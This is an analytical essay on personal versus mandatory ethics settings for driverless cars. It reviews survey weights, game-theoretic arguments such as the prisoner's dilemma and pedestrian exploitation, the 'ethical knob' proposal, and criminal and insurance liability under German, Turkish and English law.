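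The resulting goal function works in two stages. If one action threatens serious injury or death and the other at most a minor injury, the car picks the milder one. If both fall into the same severity group, it adds up the weights of each action's features and picks the action with the higher total. The researchers fitted one set of weights for critical situations, where somebody suffers a serious injury or dies, and another for all other situations. The table gives some of these weights.

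| Feature of the action | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Severe injury +0.46; death −0.70 | No harm +1.09; minor injury −0.03 |
| Severe psychological trauma | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| The person harmed had no responsibility | −1.90 | −0.72 |
| The person harmed has lived only a little of his life | −1.30 | −0.80 |
| The car seriously breaks the law | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| High environmental harm | −0.60 | −1.00 |

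The weights predict choices using the same formula as the reward model in *The Ethical Decision Head*. If two critical actions are identical except that one causes a severe injury and the other a death, their totals differ by 1.15, so the model predicts that about 76 per cent of people will choose the injury.

Combining the weights gives stranger results. Suppose the car can either kill someone who was fully responsible for the danger or severely injure someone who had no part in it. Full responsibility has a weight of zero, so killing the responsible person scores −0.70, while injuring the other person scores 0.46 − 1.90 = −1.44. The car therefore kills the responsible person. It would also let someone die rather than break a traffic law, even if breaking the law would mean the person was severely injured instead. This is because the lightest penalty for breaking the law in a critical situation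 is 1.24, slightly more than the 1.15 difference in weight between severe injury and death.

The published weights probably do not reflect what the participants wanted. All participants said a car should always take physical harm into account, while only 13 per cent said the same of legality and 21 per cent said a car should never consider it. The mismatch may have arisen because many of the estimates were so strongly correlated that the data could not reliably separate their effects. The researchers removed several of them before testing how well the model predicted choices, but the published weights come from the model that still included them, so they are not a sound basis for programming a car.

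The simplified model correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of the choices between the two actions, when guessing would get half right. Agreement between participants was also low, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people split 65 to 35 on a typical question, no single formula can be right more than 65 per cent of the time. This is a problem for any government that wants to base a mandatory setting on public choices, and collecting more answers would not solve it.

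The rule in the first stage came from a pilot study of ten people, which suggested that physical harm would decide every choice between a severe outcome and a mild one. Gros and colleagues therefore left such comparisons out of the main experiment. The six features do not distinguish passengers from third parties, or include the number of people or the probability of harm. Several participants suggested adding harm to the car's occupants. As it stands, the goal function cannot supply a passenger weight, and its age term would break the German and European rules.

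### Small risks in everyday traffic

People seem less selfish when the danger is slight. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) compared preferences about everyday risk among almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed the probability of an accident against its severity rather than simply wanting the lowest probability. The social dilemma found in the crash surveys disappeared, and average preferences hardly differed between countries.

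In an earlier German study, Krügel and Uhl (2024) measured such preferences by showing 1,807 people a yellow self-driving car between two other road users. Participants could move the car sideways through 99 positions. The risk of a collision was always very small, but it was lowest in the middle and grew exponentially toward either side. Any collision would kill everyone involved. In some versions the yellow car was empty, and in others participants were told to imagine sitting in it.

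On average, participants moved towards the vehicle with fewer people, whereas a selfish passenger would stay in the middle, because a collision on either side would kill him. In the fitted trend, an empty yellow car moved about 9 positions away from one of the other cars as the number of people in that car rose from one to five. With the participant on board, the yellow car moved about 6 positions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

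Even if that difference is real, it need not reflect selfishness. Suppose one car carries five people and the other carries one, and the risk of hitting either car doubles for every ten positions the yellow car moves towards it. If the yellow car is empty, it minimises expected deaths by moving about 12 positions from the middle, towards the car with one person. If it carries a passenger, it should move only about 8, because a collision on either side would add the passenger's death to the total.

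In a follow-up with 108 of the participants, 92 per cent correctly said that the middle was safest for the yellow car, so participants had not simply misunderstood the task.

However, this finding does not show that the social dilemma is resolved. Accepting a tiny additional risk is a much smaller sacrifice for a passenger than agreeing to certain death, so the same person could do the first and refuse the second. And because each German participant saw only one scene, the results show group averages. An average shift of 6 positions could mean that everyone moved a little, or that some moved a long way while others stayed in the middle to protect themselves, and makers of a personal setting would need to know which.

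The Germans gave a cyclist only slightly more room than a car with one occupant, and people in none of the eight countries gave cyclists a bonus beyond what their greater vulnerability justified.

### Wanting to keep the decision

Some people care about who controls the setting as well as what it does. In 2014, the robotics website Robohub polled its readers on Millar's tunnel problem, in which the car must kill either its passenger or a child. According to Robohub's *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?*, 44 per cent wanted the passenger to decide how the car responds, 33 per cent chose lawmakers and 12 per cent chose the manufacturer or designer.

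The same year, Lin cited the poll's figures of 44 per cent for the passenger and 12 per cent for manufacturers as support for a personalised setting, before arguing against one. Lin left out the 33 per cent for lawmakers. Lawmakers and manufacturers together got 45 per cent, about as much as the passenger. Moon, Millar and colleagues, who analysed the poll, point out that all the support for lawmakers came from people aged 44 or younger. The respondents were readers of a robotics site who chose to answer, and they don't represent the general public, so the poll shows little more than that manufacturers were an unpopular choice among them.

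In a later experiment on whether control affects trust, Kim (2025), in *Analysis of autonomous vehicle buyer's decisions*, reports that passengers preferred to make crash decisions themselves, and that having the choice increased both their trust in the technology and their willingness to buy. Asia Business Daily's *Can We Trust AI Decisions in Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a virtual reality test in which 48 participants met a sinkhole in the road and had five seconds to respond. They could drive straight on and die, turn right and endanger three pedestrians, or turn left and endanger two people in an oncoming car. Trust was higher when the participant had the final say than when the system decided alone.

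Deciding during an emergency is different from choosing a setting beforehand. A passenger in a driverless car may be asleep, and many crashes leave less than five seconds to respond. The experiment suggests that people value making the final decision, but it doesn't show that a setting they chose months earlier would give them the same feeling.

*Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) describes a survey of 126 people, nearly all in Germany, about what software agents in a car should do on their own. For most functions, including overtaking, participants on average wanted the agent to make suggestions or ask for approval, though their answers varied widely. A car cannot ask for approval in the middle of a crash, so a setting chosen in advance may be the closest substitute.

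### From an answer to a setting

No car on sale has an ethics setting, so researchers cannot compare these answers with what users do. The answers also seem unstable. In the sinkhole experiment, a voice message that warned of danger led to safer decisions than one that promised to save everyone. Gros and colleagues note that immersive formats such as 3D animation often lead to more utilitarian answers than text, and some of their participants said they might choose differently if asked again. A manufacturer could therefore influence a user's setting through the wording of the menu.

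Learning who died in a crash may also change people's minds. Kuhn and colleagues gave 33 people from a university an eight-minute ride in a simulator, then described crashes in which the car killed the participant, an elderly pedestrian or a child. The participants' well-being and their intention to use such a car varied with who died. The sample is small, but owners might also change their settings after a widely reported accident.

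Krügel's thesis collects objections from philosophers, including Sven Nyholm, who expects attitudes to change as people gain experience with the cars and complains that surveys record preferences without the arguments for them. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using survey data as a proxy for moral facts, since majority support for sparing the young does not show that it is right. This is a serious objection to a mandatory setting based on a vote. It matters less for a personal setting, where the aim is partly to find out what one user wants, but that user's preference still does not justify the risk it imposes on others.

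Even for that purpose, one imagined crash is not enough. Researchers could ask someone for the largest risk of death he would accept to prevent a stranger's certain death. If he says 10 per cent, his x is about 0.91. They could then ask him to position a car in the one-metre gap between the cyclist and the truck. Under the trajectory planner's simple risk model, an x of 0.91 should put the car about 41 centimetres from the middle, towards the cyclist. If he moves it only 10 centimetres, that implies an x of 0.6, and the car would need either two settings or more input from its owner.

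## Who should choose the setting

Even a setting that matched its owner's wishes exactly would also determine what happens to people who had no say in it. Some philosophers therefore want the state to require one setting in every car. Others would leave the decision to the user, write no such rule, or let users change an official default within limits.

### A prisoner's dilemma on the road

Gogoll and Müller argue that letting people choose their own settings would leave everyone worse off, including those who choose to protect themselves. They compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse when both are selfish than when neither is.

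Pan (2022) presents their example in *Autonomous cars*, a set of seminar slides on their paper. Three people travel in two cars, one alone and two together, and each is equally likely to be the one alone. A crash will kill everyone in one car or the other. If both cars minimise harm, the lone traveller dies. If both protect their own occupants, 1.5 people die on average. Each person's risk of death is therefore one in three under harm minimisation and one in two under self-protection.

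To see why self-protection is tempting, suppose chance decides which of the two cars can still act, and your setting controls the car you are in. If you protect yourself while the others minimise harm, you die only when you are alone and the other car acts, so your risk is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If you minimise harm while the others protect themselves, you die whenever you are alone and half the time when you are not, so your risk is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. The table gives your risk of dying in each case.

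| | Others minimise harm | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| You minimise harm | 33% | 67% |
| You protect yourself | 17% | 50% |

Choosing a setting that protects yourself lowers your risk by about 17 percentage points, whatever others choose. But if everyone does this, everyone's risk is 50 per cent instead of 33. According to Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gogoll and Müller expect that even people who start with unselfish settings would switch once they noticed others taking advantage of them. They want the government to impose an industry standard on manufacturers, with a single maxim: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

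### How much self-protection costs

The collective loss in this example occurs because one car carries more people than the other. With one person in each car, one person dies under either rule, and everyone's risk is 50 per cent. Each person would still prefer to be the only selfish one, but no more people would die if everyone were selfish. Since many cars carry one person, much of the benefit of a mandate would have to come from crashes in which the risks differ.

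In those crashes the benefit can be large. Suppose holding course is certain to kill a pedestrian, steering gives the passenger a 10 per cent risk of death, and you are equally likely to be the pedestrian or the passenger. Your risk of death is 5 per cent if all cars minimise harm and 50 per cent if all protect their passengers. However, capping the passenger weight at 0.9 would reduce your risk just as much.

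The argument also assumes that people care only about their own survival. In the three-person example, protecting yourself lowers your risk of death by 1/6 but raises the expected deaths among the other two by 1/3, because when you are alone and your car can act, two people die instead of you. Anyone who values a stranger's life at more than half their own (any x below about 0.67 on the ethical knob) should therefore keep the harm-minimising setting, even if everyone else is selfish.

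It is unclear how many people would choose such a setting. Bracanović assumes that personal settings would be mostly selfish and cites a poll in which 64 per cent said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. But in the German survey by Krügel and Uhl, people accepted small risks to benefit others.

Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* describes five experiments whose results are also more encouraging. People cooperated more when they programmed a car than when they dealt with others directly, even if they could reprogram it along the way. Programming seemed to make short-term selfish rewards matter less. But participants also adjusted their programs to how their counterparts behaved, so a few selfish users might still set off the decline that Gogoll and Müller predict. People may also be less generous when their own lives are at stake.

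### Making selfishness expensive

Contissa and colleagues, who invented the knob, worry about the same decline. In their lecture slides, they ask whether universal egoism would resemble the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource by each taking what suits them. To find out, they simulated 1,000 cars whose knobs start in random positions. In each of 1,000 rounds, the cars go through 1,000 crashes, each with one passenger and one pedestrian, and the knobs then move according to the cars' experience.

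The simulation draws on the public goods game, an experiment in which players secretly decide how many tokens to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players. If there are four players and the pot is doubled, each token you contribute becomes two, and you get half a token back. You lose half a token, but the group gains one. A fine of more than half a token for each token you keep would make it worth contributing.

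In the simulation, a token represents a car's altruism, and the cost of individual choices serves as the fine, which could stand for an insurance premium, a legal penalty or a bad conscience. When the cost was low, the population quickly became egoistic. At a medium cost, the average behaviour took longer to settle, and at a high cost it became altruistic. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

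The direction of the result is unsurprising, because a large enough penalty will make almost any self-interested player cooperate. It would be more useful to know how large a real premium or fine has to be, but the simulation cannot show this without realistic figures for what drivers gain from selfish settings. The choice of crash is also odd, because if one passenger faces one pedestrian and one of them must die, altruism does not reduce the number of deaths. Any benefit to the population therefore has to come from the payoffs the researchers assigned.

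Still, the simulation suggests that instead of a mandate, the government could let people choose selfish settings and charge them for the danger to others. The charge would probably deter some users, but a rich user could pay it and a pedestrian would still bear the risk.

### Who gains from a mandate?

In Gogoll and Müller's example, everyone is equally likely to be travelling alone, but real people have different habits. Suppose you travel alone on a share q of your trips. In a crash like theirs, your risk is q under a mandate and one half under universal self-protection, so the mandate makes you safer only if q is below one half. A commuter who always travels alone would therefore be safer under universal self-protection.

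The choice of setting affects people who mostly walk differently from people who mostly ride. Bracanović quotes an example from Bonnefon and colleagues, in which two companies sell cars that each eliminate 80 per cent of road deaths. With the first company's cars, the remaining deaths are divided equally between passengers and pedestrians. With the second's, nine pedestrians die for every passenger. On roads where 1,000 people used to die each year, the first company's cars would leave 100 passengers and 100 pedestrians dead, and the second's would leave 20 passengers and 180 pedestrians dead, so large numbers of buyers would choose the second company.

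The total is 200 deaths either way, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule that only minimised deaths would give no reason to prefer either company. Passengers gain what pedestrians lose, and people who never ride in a car have no setting they can change in response. This seems a better argument for regulation than the prisoner's dilemma, because it doesn't depend on everyone benefiting. *Moral Decision Making* compares regulation to speed limits, which restrict drivers' freedom to protect the wider community. But a speed limit still lets people drive more slowly, so it is closer to a cap on the passenger weight than to a single mandatory setting.

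### Would a mandate put buyers off?

A mandatory setting saves lives only if people still buy the cars. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, asked people in the United Kingdom and Japan to imagine a driverless car that cost the same as an ordinary one but was safer. In both countries, people were less willing to buy it if every car had to follow the same crash rule than if they could choose the rule. The paradox in the title is that a rule meant to minimise deaths in crashes may increase total deaths by keeping people in cars they drive themselves.

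Requiring all driverless cars to minimise harm could lead to more deaths than letting users choose the setting, even if the mandate put off only a small share of buyers. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region, and driverless cars would kill 10 if they all minimised harm or 11 if users chose their own settings. If everyone switches to driverless cars when they can choose the setting, 11 people die. Under a mandate, the number of deaths is 10 plus 90 times the share of people who refuse to switch, so the mandate saves lives only if it puts off fewer than one person in 90.

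The survey is weak evidence that so many would refuse. It analysed answers from 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan, recruited through online work platforms, and none of them had to buy anything. In the Korean experiment by Kim and colleagues, people compared whole cars, and the crash rule had no significant effect on their choices. Robotaxi passengers do not buy a car, although they could refuse to ride.

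The Japanese answers also cast doubt on the usual assumption that buyers are selfish. Most British respondents wanted a car that would save the most lives or their own family, but Japanese respondents preferred one that would save pedestrians. If they would actually choose that setting, free choice in Japan might protect pedestrians better than mandatory harm minimisation.

Feess and Muehlheusser (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, use a game-theoretic model to study what a regulator should do if buyers want protection. Minimising harm is best once a crash is unavoidable, but it discourages people from adopting safer cars. In the published version, they conclude that the regulator needs to set a rather high level of passenger protection to increase the cars' market share. The best level depends partly on how much safer the cars are and how much drivers care about other people.

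This is still a mandate, but with a more selfish setting. Fear of losing buyers is therefore a reason to doubt Gogoll and Müller's maxim, but it does not by itself justify letting each user choose. This mandate would also conflict with the European rule against giving priority to occupants.

### Leaving it to the user

The most principled argument for a personal setting is autonomy. *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* (2020) defines autonomy as the authority to make decisions of practical importance to one's own life, and argues that an adjustable setting respects it whatever the user chooses. Another argument is that if people cannot agree on whether a car should base its choice on the number of lives at stake, neither a government nor a manufacturer has obvious moral authority to decide for everyone. Contissa and colleagues add that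 people could be more willing to accept the cars if they could adjust the setting to match their own convictions.

Disagreement is a good reason for private choice when one person's choice leaves others free to make their own. People of different religions can live on the same street because nobody has to attend a neighbour's church. But a pedestrian is exposed to the settings of every car that passes him, including those he thinks immoral. The autonomy argument has the same limit as Millar's medical analogy, because the pedestrian also has a claim to decide about his own life.

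Lin objects that letting users choose the setting only moves responsibility onto them. The objection has some force, since a driver who swerves in panic has an excuse that someone who selected "egoistic" months earlier does not. Many users also do not know what a given number would make the car do. Defenders of customisable settings see the transfer of responsibility as an advantage because it narrows what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harmful outcome that people could have controlled. If users choose, manufacturers are responsible for providing the settings and users for how they set them.

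A mandatory setting would make responsibility just as clear, since the legislators who chose it could answer for it. Closing the responsibility gap is therefore a reason to write an explicit setting, whoever chooses it. Lin's doubt about giving users this burden remains.

He also argues that if a user picks an illegal position on the knob, the manufacturer is at fault too, for building that position into the car. Contissa and his co-authors accept this point, and the obvious remedy is to remove illegal positions from the knob. *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* also proposes that regulators exclude some options, such as settings that discriminate by race or gender, and compares such limits with compulsory seat belts. With these limits in place, the dispute is mostly about how wide a range of settings the law should allow.

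### Cars without a setting

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues from Kantian and utilitarian principles that cars should have no programmed rule for choosing one human life over another.

Bracanović's Kantian objection to personal settings is that a selfish user treats other people merely as a means of staying alive. Someone who orders a pizza also uses the delivery driver as a means, but the driver has agreed to deliver it. Nobody can presume that the driver would agree to be run over to keep the customer's car from hitting a truck. Under a mandatory setting, the state treats whoever is in the smaller group merely as a means, and it takes a life-and-death decision away from the individual. He does not think a referendum would solve this, because a majority can be morally wrong.

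Bracanović begins his utilitarian objection to a mandatory setting with two thought experiments. In one, a surgeon could save five patients with a healthy person's organs. In the other, the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", a computer picks healthy people at random to die as donors whenever two or more patients could live as a result. Utilitarians tend to reject such schemes because the fear they would spread could outweigh the lives saved. Bracanović expects a mandatory setting to cause similar fear and to affect more people, since nearly everyone uses the roads.

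Traffic already kills people who happen to cross the wrong street at the wrong time, and an effective mandate to minimise harm would make this less likely. Bracanović replies that the survival lottery could also lower everyone's risk of death and would still terrify people. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the lottery kills someone who is in no danger, while an unavoidable crash is about to kill somebody already at the scene. It fits best when a car swerves towards a person on the pavement, and the law could forbid that swerve and still require cars to minimise harm in other crashes.

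Bracanović concedes that a mandate would save the most lives, cars without a setting fewer, and cars with personal settings the fewest. He accepts the extra deaths without a mandate in order to avoid moral damage, much as societies refuse to torture kidnappers even when torture might save a hostage.

The ranking depends on what a car without a setting does, because it will still hit somebody. Suppose it ignores who is in danger, so its choice is effectively a coin toss. The table gives the average number of deaths in the two earlier examples.

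| | Harm minimisation | Coin toss | Self-protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people in two cars | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Certain death of a pedestrian or a 10% risk to the passenger | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

The coin toss comes second in the bottom row, as Bracanović says, but in the top row it is no better than universal self-protection.

Most planners would not choose at random. A planner that adds up expected harm and treats everyone alike is already minimising harm, even if its designers never call this an ethics setting. To build what Bracanović wants, engineers would have to make the planner ignore how many people it might hit and how badly it might hurt them. That would also affect how the car passes cyclists in ordinary driving, so the engineers would still be deciding who bears the risk.

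### Pedestrians who take advantage

A car that always acts cautiously may also be easy to exploit. Yoo and Slavkovik, in *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, consider a pedestrian who illegally steps into the road in front of an autonomous vehicle. If she knows the car will always stop, she has no reason to wait. They propose putting two kinds of car on the road, one that gives priority to people outside it and one that gives priority to its occupants.

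In their game, the pedestrian and the car each choose once, at the same time, whether to go or stop. The cars do not learn from experience. An outsider-priority car would rather stop than risk a collision, and an insider-priority car has the opposite preference. The pedestrian knows the share p of cars that give priority to outsiders, but not which kind is approaching. Her payoff is c if the car lets her cross, e if she waits, and a if both go, where c > e > a.

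If she goes, the outsider-priority cars stop and the others do not, so her expected payoff is p · c + (1 − p) · a. Going is at least as good as waiting when

p ≥ (e − a) / (c − a)

With invented payoffs of 1 for crossing, 0 for waiting and −10 for a possible collision, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If a collision counts as −100, the threshold rises to 99 per cent. Below the threshold, the pedestrian always waits and every car drives on. At or above it, two outcomes are stable. She may wait as before, or she may step out, in which case outsider-priority cars stop and insider-priority cars keep going.

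Yoo and Slavkovik suggest keeping the share close to but below 100 per cent, so that the few assertive cars discourage pedestrians from stepping out. But under their own equations, a pedestrian still does better by stepping out when the share is 95 per cent. With the first set of payoffs, she gets 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 for stepping out and nothing for waiting. If she steps out, one encounter in 20 ends in a possible collision. The assertive cars reliably deter her only when the share is below the threshold, and then she never gets to cross in front of any car.

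The insider-priority car also does little to protect its passenger by driving on, since braking for a pedestrian seldom endangers the passenger. Even a completely egoistic setting on the ethical knob would not require it to drive on. Yoo and Slavkovik say they are modelling dilemmas in which a collision is unavoidable, but in their game a car can avoid a collision by stopping. The model therefore applies more to assertive driving than to crash choices.

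If a mixture of cars were desirable, neither free choice nor a single mandatory setting would reliably produce it. If most users chose to protect themselves, the share of outsider-priority cars would fall below the threshold, and a government that wanted a particular share would have to ration the settings. Yoo and Slavkovik also hope that manufacturers will advertise the principles their cars follow. If each car carried a visible label, pedestrians could step out in front of outsider-priority cars and wait for the others. Users of outsider-priority cars would then spend more time stopped, which would give them another reason to switch settings.

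### A default that users can change

Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and ethical settings*, proposes a compromise in which the law requires a default setting and users have limited control over it. He draws on research into choice architecture, the study of how the presentation of options affects what people choose. Yoo and Slavkovik note that most people accept defaults for decisions as different as retirement contributions and organ donation, even when the alternatives are simple.

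If people treated crash settings the same way, a default could achieve most of what a mandate does. In the three-person example, suppose the default is harm minimisation and a share s of users switch to self-protection. An extra person dies only when the lone traveller's car can act and its user has switched, so the average number of deaths is 1 + s/2. If 20 per cent switch, the average is 1.1, compared with 1 under a mandate and 1.5 if everyone chooses self-protection. However, users would still be tempted to switch, and more might do so as they learned what the setting does.

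Limits on the user's control can remove that temptation. If the default is impartial and users may only move the setting towards altruism, nobody can choose self-protection and the prisoner's dilemma does not arise. This range would also fit the German and European rules better than a full knob. A person could still volunteer to take more risk himself, which is the part of the autonomy argument that is hardest to dispute. The law might allow this only when he is alone in the car, because an altruistic setting also endangers his passengers. But this range would not satisfy buyers who want the car to put them first. If many people refused driverless cars for this reason, a country would have to decide how much extra danger to pedestrians to accept in exchange for more buyers.

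A default also works partly because people do not think about it, which is a problem for the argument that personal settings let users exercise autonomy. A user who keeps the default may agree with it or may never have opened the menu. The car could require users to choose a setting before driving, but then fewer of them would probably end up with the one the legislature preferred.

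## Liability and insurance for a chosen setting

When a car's ethics setting leads to a death, it may be unclear who should be charged and who should compensate the victim's family. Contissa and colleagues compare the liability of the driver of an ordinary car, someone who programmed an automated car with fixed behaviour, and a user who chose the car's setting. They find that the same death could make one of them criminally liable but not another.

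### Driver, programmer and user

Much depends on the necessity defence, which protects someone who causes harm to avert a danger. Countries define it differently, but it usually has these conditions:

- The offender faces a present danger of serious bodily harm.
- He did not bring the danger about himself and has no other way to avoid it.
- What he does is proportionate to the danger.

The table gives the 2017 paper's view of holding course, on the assumption that the driver did nothing to create the danger.

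| Who decided | (a) Several pedestrians or one passer-by | (b) One pedestrian or the passenger | (c) Several pedestrians or the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Defensible, since he did not deliberately kill anyone | Necessity applies | Necessity applies |
| Programmer | Doubtful | Depends on the country | Indefensible everywhere |
| User | Indefensible, but the knob has no effect here | Necessity may apply | Necessity may apply |

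In case (a), the driver relies on the difference between killing and letting die. Contissa and colleagues think this difference disappears once somebody decides in advance what the car will do.

In cases (b) and (c), a driver who holds his course saves his own life, so he can plead necessity even if several pedestrians die. A programmer who writes the same behaviour into the software is in no danger. In countries that let people plead necessity when they act to save others, the programmer would escape punishment in case (b) whichever way the car went. Elsewhere, both choices are legally doubtful because he has arbitrarily picked one life over another. In case (c), he has programmed the car to let many people die instead of one.

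A user, like the driver, can say that his own life was at stake. The ethical knob therefore shifts the decision from someone the defence seldom covers to the user, whom it may cover.

This analysis leaves out the fact that in cases (b) and (c), the passenger is safe as long as the car holds its course, and only swerving to save the pedestrians would endanger him. A court might conclude that he faced no danger that made it necessary to kill anyone, and ask instead whether the law can require people to sacrifice themselves to avoid hitting somebody. It may well acquit him on that ground too, but the necessity defence fits better when a truck drifts into the car's lane and the car can escape only by running over a pedestrian on the pavement.

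### Is the danger present when someone chooses the setting?

Abanoz Öztürk (2025), in *Otonom Sürüş Sistemlerindeki İkilem Hallerinde Zorunluluk Halinin Uygulanabilirliği*, compares how German and Turkish criminal law would treat dilemmas in autonomous driving. Section 34 of the German code, which covers one of the code's two kinds of necessity, makes an act lawful if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms. Killing someone who poses no threat in order to save others does not pass this test, because German law treats every life as equal and does not let a larger number of lives outweigh a smaller one.

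Section 35 excuses the offender from punishment, but the act remains unlawful. It covers dangers to the life, body or freedom of the offender, his family or someone close to him, on the assumption that only such dangers put him under overwhelming pressure. A programmer would almost never qualify, since the passengers are strangers to him. Turkish law allows a necessity defence for people who act to protect strangers, but the danger must be grave and certain.

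Scholars disagree about whether a programmer faces a present danger. Some say he does not, because he writes the code long before any crash and has time to consult a lawyer. Others reply that the code takes effect only once the danger has arisen, and that deciding calmly doesn't rule out the defence. Abanoz Öztürk finds no present danger at the time of programming, but accepts that there is one when the car faces the dilemma.

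The same objection applies to the user. Someone who selects an "egoistic" setting months before his car kills a pedestrian was not in danger or under pressure when he chose it. The user and the programmer both fail the test if courts look at the moment of choice, and both pass if courts look at the moment of the crash. In the second case, the user's only advantage over the programmer is that he was protecting his own life.

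Scholars also disagree about whether the user is the offender. The German scholars Armin Engländer and Philipp Weber have argued that the user can be, Weber because a buyer might set the car's priorities before driving. Abanoz Öztürk disagrees, since the user of a fully automated car does not drive it and it is hard to say which of the user's acts caused the death. Setting a knob would be such an act, but it would not necessarily clear the manufacturer. Those who wrote the software could count as participants in an unlawful act even though the law excuses the user. The manufacturer's staff might then be prosecuted for a death for which the user is not punished. Contissa and colleagues, by contrast, expect the knob to leave manufacturers with little more liability than they have for ordinary cars.

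A legal excuse is also a poor basis for designing a product. According to Kirchmair, the German ethics commission held that a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably, and it warned against turning such judgements into rules for software.

### Killing an innocent person to save others

As Contissa and colleagues note, the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio argues that the law does not generally allow anyone to kill an innocent person to save others. He therefore rejects programming cars simply to minimise deaths.

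In 1884, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder for killing a companion for food, although they had reason to think he was dying anyway. In 2000, the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the operation would kill the weaker one. The stronger twin had a 94 per cent chance of surviving it, and without it both would probably have died within months. But the weaker twin endangered her sister by depending on her and had little time to live in any case, and judges approved the operation beforehand. None of this is true when a car swerves towards a passer-by on the pavement.

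Santoni de Sio gives two main reasons for the law's caution: lives cannot be added up on a common scale, and a person's right not to be killed is stronger than other people's claim to be rescued. He concludes that cars should not be designed to hit people who would otherwise not have been involved in the crash. This contradicts the rule that the knob's inventors propose for case (a), where the car steers into one passer-by to save several pedestrians. If a manufacturer followed their advice, a court might regard the swerve as an unlawful killing.

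He hoped that legal doctrine could produce agreement among people with different moral principles. *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* argues that his answer does not achieve this. That seems reasonable, since lawyers disagree about necessity too. Many German scholars recognise an unwritten excuse for killing some people to save others when all of them share the same danger. If three people are in the road and the car must hit either one of them or the other two, this excuse might cover a programmer who makes it hit the one. Till Zimmermann suggests that at least 1.51 people must be saved for each person killed, which this example would satisfy. Abanoz Öztürk would accept the excuse only if all three had helped to create the danger, for example by standing in the road illegally. The excuse would not cover a swerve towards somebody on the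 pavement.

The source of the danger can matter in case (b) as well. Some German scholars think a car may lawfully brake and hit a pedestrian who stepped into the road illegally, rather than turn into a forest and endanger its passengers. On this view, the user needs no excuse, whatever his setting. But if the car swerves onto the pavement to avoid an animal and save its passenger, killing a pedestrian there is unlawful, because the pedestrian did nothing to cause the danger.

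### A remote risk against a certain death

An extreme setting is more likely to fail the proportionality condition than any other. Contissa and colleagues imagine a user who values his own life 99 times as much as a stranger's, so that x = 0.99. Steering away would give him a 2 per cent risk of dying, while holding course would certainly kill a third party. The car holds its course, as in the earlier table of worked examples. In a hundred such crashes, a hundred third parties would die to save an average of two passengers.

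In case (b), the user can at least say that one of the two had to die. Here, steering would probably have saved both, so his claim that the killing was necessary is much weaker. Section 34 of the German code also requires courts to compare the degree of danger on each side, and a 2 per cent risk weighs very little against a certain one. The 2017 paper expresses doubt that the defence would still apply and leaves regulators or courts to decide how much selfishness to allow.

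The user chooses a setting without knowing which kind of crash he will have. At x = 0.99, he might have a defence for that choice if both deaths were certain, but none for the same choice if his own risk were 2 per cent. He is deciding about every combination of risks the car may meet, whereas an ordinary driver who refuses to swerve decides only about one danger he can see.

### Compensation and premiums

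Even if necessity protects the user from punishment, he may have to compensate the victim's family. Under Turkish law, for example, a judge can order whatever payment seems fair from someone who damages another person's property out of necessity. Civil courts can also consider the victim's behaviour, which the knob's setting cannot reflect. In a 2003 English case, the court held a pedestrian who had crossed against the lights 80 per cent responsible for his injuries and the driver liable for the rest.

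Since a selfish setting makes claims from victims' families more likely, Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for it or offer less cover. Less cover would be a bad solution if it left the victim's family unpaid. An insurer could instead pay the family and recover some of the money from the user.

A selfish setting might raise the premium too little to discourage many people from choosing it. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a car must choose between its passenger and a pedestrian once in 10 million years of driving. If a death costs the insurer 1 million euros, a setting that always sacrifices the pedestrian adds at most 10 cents a year to the premium. A government that wanted to discourage such settings would then have to add a tax or a fine.

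The setting probably matters more to insurers in ordinary driving. In the simple model of a car passing between a cyclist and a truck, increasing x from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the cyclist's risk from 0.25 to 0.81 and cuts the passenger's from 0.25 to 0.01. Insurance for harm to third parties should then cost more, and insurance for the passenger's own injuries should cost less. The reverse would be true for an altruistic user. Insurers could price policies this way only if they knew the setting for each trip, because a user could otherwise buy a policy at 0.5 and drive at 0.9.

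The manufacturer remains liable for the choices it makes itself. These include any illegal settings on the knob, which under the German decree could be all those above 0.5. The manufacturer's default also decides ties at the impartial setting, so in case (b) it is again in the programmer's position. If a faulty risk estimate makes the car do the opposite of what the user chose, the fault lies with the product.

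### Hired and shared cars

"The Ethical Knob" treats each car as having one user, who is also the passenger. In a hired car, the user could be the owner, the person who booked the trip or the person on board. An employer who books a taxi for an employee and selects "egoistic" is protecting someone else's life, so he is in much the same position as a programmer. So is a robotaxi company that fixes one setting for its whole fleet. If the car is empty, there is no passenger to protect, and Abanoz Öztürk points out that nobody could excuse endangering a pedestrian to save the vehicle from damage.

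A taxi company has obligations to its passengers that it does not have to pedestrians. *Innovation and Balance of Legal Regulation and Ethical Governance in Autonomous Driving* (2025) examines this under the Chinese Civil Code, which makes a carrier liable for a passenger's death unless the passenger's own health, intentional misconduct or gross negligence caused it. The paper argues that the duty to protect passengers has limits and does not entitle the operator to break the law to the detriment of a pedestrian.

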